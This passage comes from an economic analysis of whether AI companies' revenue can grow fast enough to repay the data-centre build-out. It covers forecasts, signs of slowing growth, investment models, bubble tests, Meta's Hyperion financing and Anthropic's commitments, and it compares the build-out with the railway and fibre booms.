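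Charging by usage also helps spending grow quickly. A company that pays by the token can double its bill without a formal decision, and adjust its budget rules later, though spending can also fall without one. Bain reports that companies are already moving operating budgets from headcount to tokens. If that lasts, it would give AI sellers access to far more money than software budgets provide.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue and its number of large customers both rose about 12-fold in a year (Ehsan). Most of the growth has therefore probably come from more companies becoming large customers, with the average one spending about as much as a year ago. This growth can continue for a while, since Anthropic's 11,900 large customers are a small share of the world's big organisations, but it will end once most big organisations are buying.

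Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If more than half of people already use it, the number of users can't double. Consumer revenue therefore has to grow mainly by charging existing users, most of whom pay nothing, or by showing them advertisements.

Falling prices account for only part of the 20-fold rise in the two developers' sales. The CFA UK post says that each 10% cut in token prices raises usage by 12% to 18%. At that rate, the 88% fall in average prices would have multiplied spending by only 1.2 to 3.4.

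### The limit set by the whole economy

No market can outgrow the economy for long. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast, but it shows that the present growth rate must end fairly soon unless AI makes the economy itself grow faster than it ever has.

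The limit starts to matter well before that point. At a steady growth rate, the yearly increase keeps getting bigger, so growth is hardest to sustain in the last year.

| Required sales | AI sales added in the final year | World GDP added in that year | AI's increase as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion by 2031 | $0.5 trillion | $7.3 trillion | 7% |
| $3.55 trillion by 2032 | $1.4 trillion | $7.7 trillion | 18% |
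| $6 trillion by 2031 | $3.0 trillion | $7.3 trillion | 42% |

AI sales could in principle rise by an amount equal to 42% of the world's growth, because AI sold to businesses can replace other spending, as it did at the hospital. But if sellers keep a quarter of the value of the work AI does, an extra $3 trillion of sales means that AI takes over another $12 trillion of paid work in twelve months, about a sixth of the world's wage bill by then. The figure would be smaller if AI did some work that nobody was being paid to do, as it might, but it would have to be much smaller for the hospitals, banks and insurers of the last few pages to keep up.

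Bain's answer is for the world economy to grow about one percentage point faster each year. IANS quotes David Crawford as saying that sustainable funding "may require" this, which makes it a condition for the build-out to pay, not a prediction. World growth after inflation has averaged about 3% in recent decades, so the extra point would be an increase of about a third. With it, world GDP would rise by about $9.1 trillion in the final year, and AI's increase would still be a third of that. There is a precedent in the United States, where annual growth in output per hour rose by about a point, or slightly more, in the decade after 1995, when companies were buying computers and connecting them to the internet. Bain's scenario requires a similar rise worldwide, starting almost at once.

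IDC predicts that AI will create a cumulative $22.5 trillion in value by 2031. If that covers 2026 to 2031, AI sales over those years would total about $4 trillion (18% of the value) on the $1.5 trillion path and $11.7 trillion (52%) on Bain's path. McKinsey's forecast implied that sellers would capture 10% to 20% of the value. Sellers could therefore reach $1.5 trillion with an ordinary share of the gains IDC expects, but reaching $6 trillion would require either much larger gains or about half of the gains IDC expects.

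IDC also credits AI with keeping GDP growth stable over the past two years, especially in the United States and China. This is limited evidence that AI can earn revenue, because building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction whether or not anyone ever pays to use it.

### What the forecasters expect

Some people close to the industry expect growth to continue at about the present speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he found it hard to see the industry not earning trillions of dollars before 2030. Even $2 trillion by the end of 2029 would take a doubling every year from mid-2026, the same pace as Bain's path. He also said that Anthropic doesn't buy computing as if its own growth, then about tenfold a year, were sure to continue, because the company could go bankrupt if growth were only somewhat lower.

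The developers' own targets are lower than that. OpenAI expects more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI is projecting that its revenue will exceed $280B in 2030*, which reposts a Bloomberg report from early 2026. Anthropic's reported goal is nearly $200 billion by the end of the decade, which brings the total to about $480 billion. The two companies now make a little over half of all AI sales. If they meet their targets and keep that share, the whole market would be worth $850 billion to $950 billion in 2030. The $1.5 trillion path reaches $976 billion in mid-2030, and Bain's reaches almost $3 trillion. The targets OpenAI and Anthropic have given investors are therefore roughly consistent with the smallest of the required sums, but fall far short of the others.

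Both companies have tended to beat their targets. In July 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic, whose base case was $2 billion in sales for the year, was already selling at an annual rate of $4 billion. OpenAI reportedly planned to reach $100 billion in sales in 2028 or 2029, but Altman has since talked of 2027 (Fortune, 2025). To meet that date, OpenAI would need to double today's $50 billion.

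You and Bye, who don't predict a particular path, distinguish between growth from better models and growth from diffusion, the spread of a product to people who could already benefit from it. Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up. OpenAI's revenue has followed this pattern more than once. It was about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to a yearly rate above $1 billion in 2023, and in 2024 growth slowed to threefold. Epoch AI fitted growth rates to OpenAI's published revenue and found that growth fell from 13.8-fold a year to 3.2-fold at the end of 2023. Then coding agents became good enough for daily work in late 2025, and the two developers' combined growth accelerated sharply again.

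If each big improvement in the models starts a new S-curve, revenue can keep growing quickly for as long as the improvements come. If coding agents were the last large step for a while, growth should slow soon. You and Bye expect sales to keep rising even then. They think AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if the two developers' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and the models stop improving at that point. To reach $300 billion by then, revenue would have to grow about threefold a year from the latest combined rate of $131 billion.

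### Signs of slowing

The clearest sign that growth has slowed for at least one large seller is that OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If it had kept growing 3.2-fold a year from $13 billion in August 2025, it would have reached about $61 billion by the end of November 2026. Three-fold growth, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, would have brought it to $56 billion.

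Even counting the flat autumn, it has still grown about 2.7-fold a year since August 2025, faster than any of the three required paths. The flat spell would matter more if it lasted into the spring.

Ehsan notes that Anthropic warns in its filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. This is weak evidence, because a company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a risk but rarely for including one. Its results are more informative, with revenue growing 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second and 1.5-fold from the second to the third. Mowshowitz blames the slower third quarter mostly on temporary causes: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's competing model was impressive, and some people say businesses use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the run-rate did rise 14% in October, though one busy month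 can change that figure a lot.

Even the slow third quarter's pace would mean more than fourfold growth if it continued for a year. Whether the market reaches the required sums depends on how quickly growth slows. You and Bye sketch a typical slowdown, from tripling each year to doubling, then 50% a year, then 20% to 30%. The table applies this pattern to the whole market from June 2026, using 25% for the later years, and includes two versions in which growth slows sooner.

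| Middle of | Tripling, doubling, 50%, then 25% a year | Doubling twice, 50%, then 25% a year | Doubling once, 50%, then 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $175 billion | $175 billion | $175 billion |
| 2027 | $525 billion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| 2028 | $1,050 billion | $700 billion | $525 billion |
| 2029 | $1,575 billion | $1,050 billion | $656 billion |
| 2030 | $1,969 billion | $1,313 billion | $820 billion |
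| 2031 | $2,461 billion | $1,641 billion | $1,025 billion |

The first version passes $1.5 trillion in 2029 and comes close to the $2.6 trillion needed to repay Bain's spending figure under the common assumptions. The second just passes $1.5 trillion in 2031, and the third falls short of that by almost a third. None reaches $3.55 trillion by 2032, and all stay far below $6 trillion. The 34% rise in the five months since June fits the second and third versions better than the first.

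Next year's sales won't do much to distinguish Bain's path from the market in the last column, because both would be at about $350 billion in mid-2027. By mid-2028 Bain's path would be at $720 billion and the market in the last column at $525 billion, a gap too wide for accounting differences to explain. Companies have to order much of the equipment that will start running in 2028 and 2029 before the mid-2028 figures are available.

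## What investors' behaviour and earlier building booms show

Orders for data centres that open in 2028 and 2029 are evidence of how much AI companies expect to sell in those years. If a bakery buys a second oven, anyone who knows the oven's price and the bakery's margin can work out roughly how many more loaves the owner hopes to sell. Economists call this inference revealed preference. It measures the buyer's expectations, which may be wrong.

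### The productivity gain that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply this reasoning to the five hyperscalers' capex. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last machine only just earns its cost. If better technology makes AI twice as productive, the company wants twice as much equipment. The calculation takes four steps:

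1. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2,452 billion.
3. Suppose they now want m times as much equipment as before. In the first year they replace a quarter of the old stock and buy the extra equipment, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. The total comes to $620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75).
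4. Setting this equal to $2,452 billion gives m = 2.7.

AI would need to have become about 2.7 times as productive for the spending to break even. This figure is the same whether investors want a 10% or 15% return, because the required return affects the old stock and the new one equally.

In this model, AI made up about 3% of the economy before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP. Orders can't show what happens after 2027, so Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

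| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities are not estimates. The last column is more useful here because it shows that, without another jump, the five companies would eventually want to spend little more than half of what they are spending in 2026. Bain's projection of $1.5 trillion in 2031 covers more companies but fits the middle row best, so Bain seems to assume another advance about as large as the one so far.

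The model also implies that the AI sector's annual output, which includes the five companies' older cloud businesses, has to rise from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion once the equipment ordered through 2027 is in use. The increase is about $1.5 trillion a year, or six times what AI's customers now pay.

The estimate of 2.7 doesn't depend heavily on any one input. The least certain is the $1,090 billion of capex for 2027, since no company has given formal guidance for that year, but if capex stayed at its 2026 level the estimate would still be 2.4. Excluding 2022 spending on things like Amazon's warehouses would raise the estimate.

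A more serious problem is that the method assumes the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their result shows the gain managers believe in, and that if it doesn't arrive, the build-out will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. The companies are building for a gain several times larger than buyers of AI expect. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues thought AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, and the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add about 0.7 percentage points over ten.

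### Spending to keep up with rivals

Companies might also spend this much without expecting AI sales to cover it. Suppose two search companies each make a profit of $100 billion a year, and an AI upgrade costs $30 billion. If only one upgrades, it takes $50 billion of profit from the other. The table shows the first company's profit after paying for any upgrade.

| | Rival doesn't upgrade | Rival upgrades |
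|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't upgrade | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Company upgrades | $120 billion | $70 billion |

The company is $20 billion better off if it upgrades, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both upgrade and end up with $70 billion each. Each made the best choice available to it, but together they have spent $60 billion and customers pay no more than before.

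Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, which showed that competitors in a winner-takes-all research race together invest more than they would if they cooperated. Van Nieuwerburgh cites work on AI by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), which argues that competition for future profits can lead to exceptionally large investment even when the outcome is very uncertain.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call the hyperscalers' spending partly defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with model developers. It is hard to say how much of the spending is defensive. If a third of the increase since 2022 were, the productivity gain implied by Wachter and Wachter's method would fall from 2.7 to about 2.1, and the extra GDP from 5% to about 3.5%.

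Wachter and Wachter tried to allow for the race by treating each company as the only survivor. The implied gain then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This only partly solves the problem, because a company that is racing spends more than its own sales prospects justify, and the extra spending would still appear in the calculation as optimism about productivity.

The race argument weakens the link between spending and expected revenue. Alphabet could lose money on every AI data centre it builds and still be better off than if it had let a competitor take its search business. It would repay its lenders from search advertising. A company without an older business, such as OpenAI, has no other source of repayment.

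### Tests for a bubble

Economists define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that expected future cash can't explain. Wang and Chen review the main ways of detecting one and propose using several together, because each can mislead on its own.

The most direct method is to estimate what a company's future cash flows are worth today and compare that with its share price. The result depends heavily on guesses about distant profits. A model developer looks cheap if it ends up keeping a large share of the value of office work, and expensive if competition passes most of that value to customers.

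Another method uses only prices. It tests whether a price is explosive, meaning that its rises get larger as the price gets higher. In an ordinary price series, the size of the next change doesn't depend on how high the price already is. Statisticians can also date when the explosive growth began, as Peter Phillips and colleagues did for American technology shares of the 1990s. But a company's sales can grow explosively too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 12-fold in a year, and a share price that followed revenue would also test as explosive.

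Other methods look for accelerating swings in prices, measure hype in news and social media, or check whether companies are rushing to sell shares. Wang and Chen's last check is a version of the required-revenue calculation.

They don't run these tests themselves, but conclude from published evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in private model developers, application makers with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They find more support for the prices of the largest chip and cloud companies, which have high sales and margins. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute think tank, says more bluntly that the stock market "looks bubbly".

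The data centres could still repay their cost if share prices fell. Wang and Chen cite research on past industry booms which found that a sharp rise in share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't lower average returns. Lenders have been more cautious than shareholders. The BIS economists note that AI share prices have risen far above what debt markets imply. Part of that gap is normal, because a lender gets the same interest whether AI does well or spectacularly well.

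### When the companies' own cash runs short

Until recently, hyperscalers paid for data centres mostly out of their operating cash flow. Shareholders may complain about low returns, but they can't demand their money back on a fixed date, so the companies could wait a long time for the investment to pay off. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' capex will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. From then on, more of the money has to come from lenders, who must be repaid on schedule.

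Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft quotes estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley that hyperscalers need about $2.9 trillion of data centres from 2025 to 2028, and that more than half of the money will come from outside the companies. About $1.15 trillion would be debt, including $800 billion of private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

There may not be enough of this money for a much larger build-out. According to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*, investors have committed nearly $700 billion to direct-lending and infrastructure funds, bonds backed by data centres and their rents could raise about $50 billion a year, and riskier corporate debt could supply another $150 billion through 2030. Together these sources would provide a little over $1 trillion by 2030, and some of it will go to other industries. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario of nearly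 $9 trillion would need about $3.6 trillion of debt if the same share were borrowed.

Investors also demand higher returns when capital is scarcer. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reports that the boom is putting pressure on capital markets. Wachter and Wachter estimate that if AI came to dominate the economy, investors might require a return on shares about 3.5 percentage points higher than they do now. Raising the required return from 10% to 13.5% would increase the sales that Van Nieuwerburgh's campus needs by about 13%, which would take his $3.55 trillion figure to about $4 trillion.

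### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which is planned to draw about 2 gigawatts, is an example of how the new funding works. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% to funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) reports that Beignet Investor, a company created for the purpose, borrowed about $27.3 billion from the asset manager PIMCO and other bond investors. The debt equals roughly 90% of the project's $30 billion asset value.

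The project has borrowed so much that a 9% fall in the value of the campus would wipe out the owners' share, which is only about $2.7 billion. The project is forecast to have $1.12 of cash for every dollar it owes in interest and repayments, so it could not pay in full if cash fell 11% short of the forecast.

Meta will rent the campus for up to five four-year terms. If it doesn't renew, a residual-value guarantee requires it to pay if the site is then worth less than the owners and lenders expected. Meta is therefore likely to pay whether or not it renews. But accounting rules assess renewal and the guarantee payment separately, and neither may be likely enough on its own to count as a debt. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum", according to 许. Beignet's own debt also stays off Meta's balance sheet, because Meta owns only a minority of the venture.

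The $30 billion pays for buildings, power, cooling and connections, but not the chips, which would cost roughly another $56 billion at the prices in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus model. Outside lenders therefore finance the parts that last about 20 years, the length of the five leases, and leave Meta to pay for the chips, which go out of date sooner. Debt would be about a third of the campus's total cost, including chips.

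That makes the lenders safer than the 90% suggests, as long as Meta stays healthy. Meta's rent doesn't depend on AI sales, and Meta can pay it from advertising revenue. Technology companies' share of direct lending in the United States rose from 22% in 2010 to 44% in 2025, according to BIS figures reported by EconoTimes, and many of those borrowers have far less income than Meta. 许 reports that structures of this type have about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold around half of it. If that is right, losses would reach banks as well as specialist funds. Van Nieuwerburgh still thinks it is too early to call this a risk to the whole financial system. He is more worried that nobody can see who would bear the losses.

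### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has to pay its suppliers from AI sales and investors' money alone. The filing for its share sale lists $900.9 billion of commitments, about half of it due by the end of 2030. That half averages nearly $110 billion a year over a little more than four years, while Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter ran at about $40 billion a year. The leases and cloud contracts described earlier add up to slightly more than the filing's total, so they probably overlap.

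Whether it can pay depends on how fast it grows from its October run-rate of $81 billion.

| Sales growth a year | Sales from November 2026 to the end of 2030 | Commitments due per dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about $560 billion | 80 cents |
| 50% | about $890 billion | 50 cents |
| 100% | about $2.0 trillion | 23 cents |

Anthropic's sales need to grow a little under 50% a year to keep its computing costs at the third quarter's 58 cents per dollar of sales. That is close to the growth the whole market needs to reach $1.5 trillion in 2031. Anthropic's reported goal of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade corresponds to the first row. Either that goal is out of date or Anthropic expects to spend most of its revenue on suppliers. The $131 billion it holds would cover a little over a year of the payments.

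If Anthropic's growth slowed to 25%, it would probably try to renegotiate, and its suppliers would have to find other customers while AI sales in general were disappointing.

### How large the boom is beside earlier ones

Van Nieuwerburgh's drafts compare AI spending with earlier building booms. The latest puts AI spending at about 3.2% of GDP a year, but his figures for both AI and the earlier booms have changed between drafts.

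| Boom in the United States | Van Nieuwerburgh, March 2026 | Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026, as reported by 许 |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025 to 2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865 to 1890) | 2.2% (1870 to 1890) |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | about 1.1% |
| Electricity | 1.1% | about 0.5% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% | about 1.1% |

At 3.2% of GDP, AI would be nearly one and a half times as large as the railway boom and three times as large as the fibre boom. These are averages over many years. The order changes when single years are compared, since Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts railway spending at 6% of GDP in 1870. The AI figure is also a projection, and Greenstein's doubts about the building scenario apply to it. The five hyperscalers' capex, including what they spend abroad, is about 2.4% of American GDP in 2026. That is already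 well above the fibre boom's peak, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5%.

Highways are a poor guide to repayment because, unlike railways and fibre, they never had to earn a return for investors. Governments paid for them, mostly from fuel taxes.

### Who paid for the railways and who used them

Railways started earning as soon as trains ran, and by 1890 American railways took in about $1 billion a year, roughly 7% of GDP. That is a larger share of an economy than AI would need, since Bain's $6 trillion would be 3.9% of world GDP in 2031. But the railways reached that share in only one country, and it took them about 60 years.

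Many of the railway investors lost money anyway. Companies built about 33,000 miles of track in the few years before the financial panic of 1873, often through places with few people and little freight. Railways competing between the same cities cut their prices but still owed the same interest on their bonds. *Financed Like Utilities*, by the newsletter writer vedanjanam, notes that the panics of 1873 and 1893 bankrupted hundreds of railways. After 1893, court-appointed managers ran about a quarter of the country's track. Shareholders and bondholders, many of them in Europe, took the losses.

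The trains kept running while bankers reorganised the failed railway companies with less debt, so the new owners could make a profit at freight rates that had ruined the old ones. The average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile fell from nearly 2 cents in 1870 to about three-quarters of a cent in 1900, partly because prices in general fell. Farmers and manufacturers got most of the benefit.

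The network also kept growing, from 164,000 miles in 1890 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, according to Wachter and Wachter. About 63% of that peak mileage has since closed, though mostly decades later, when cars and lorries took the traffic.

### Fibre

Telecoms companies expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Their capital spending in the United States rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, much of it borrowed. When the sector crashed in 2002, less than 3% of the fibre the companies had laid was in use. Better equipment at the ends of the cables had also multiplied the amount of data each strand could carry, so they needed far less fibre.

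Investors lost about $2 trillion, according to vedanjanam. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network with many undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with listed assets of $22.4 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at less than 2% of those assets.

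The traffic did come several years later, with online video and cloud computing. By then most of the fibre belonged to companies that had bought it cheaply, and some of the main beneficiaries, such as Google and Netflix, had not paid to lay it.

### Chips can't wait for customers

Fibre left unused in 2002 still worked in 2010, but a chip left unused in 2026 would be worth very little by 2034. The table shows how much of an asset's value its owner loses if the asset earns nothing at first and then a steady amount for the rest of its life, assuming a required return of 10%.

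| Asset | Assumed life | Lost if the first three years earn nothing | Lost if the first six years earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 6 years | 57% | 100% |
| Data-centre buildings and power | 20 years | 29% | 51% |
| Railway track or fibre | 30 years | 26% | 46% |

Computing equipment is two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so three empty years would cost the owner nearly half the investment. A railway in the same position would lose about a quarter. The buyers of a bankrupt AI company would also get less than the buyers of a bankrupt railway, because the buildings and grid connections would be useful for decades but the chips would need replacing within a few years.

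By Van Nieuwerburgh's split of costs, only about 1% of GDP a year, out of the 3.2% spent on AI, goes into assets that last. That is about the same share as in the fibre boom and less than half the share in the railway boom. AI is therefore a larger boom than the railways in total spending, but not in the lasting assets it will leave behind.

The short life of chips also has an advantage. A company can put up the building, connect the power and wait to order chips until it has a customer, whereas a railway can't sell tickets on a half-built line. If demand disappoints, owners can stop replacing chips, and the surplus will disappear in a few years. The fibre glut held prices down for much longer because the cables didn't wear out. This doesn't help investors in the buildings. A lender who has financed 90% of a campus needs a tenant for most of 20 years, and over that time the tenant will have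 to buy new chips three or more times.
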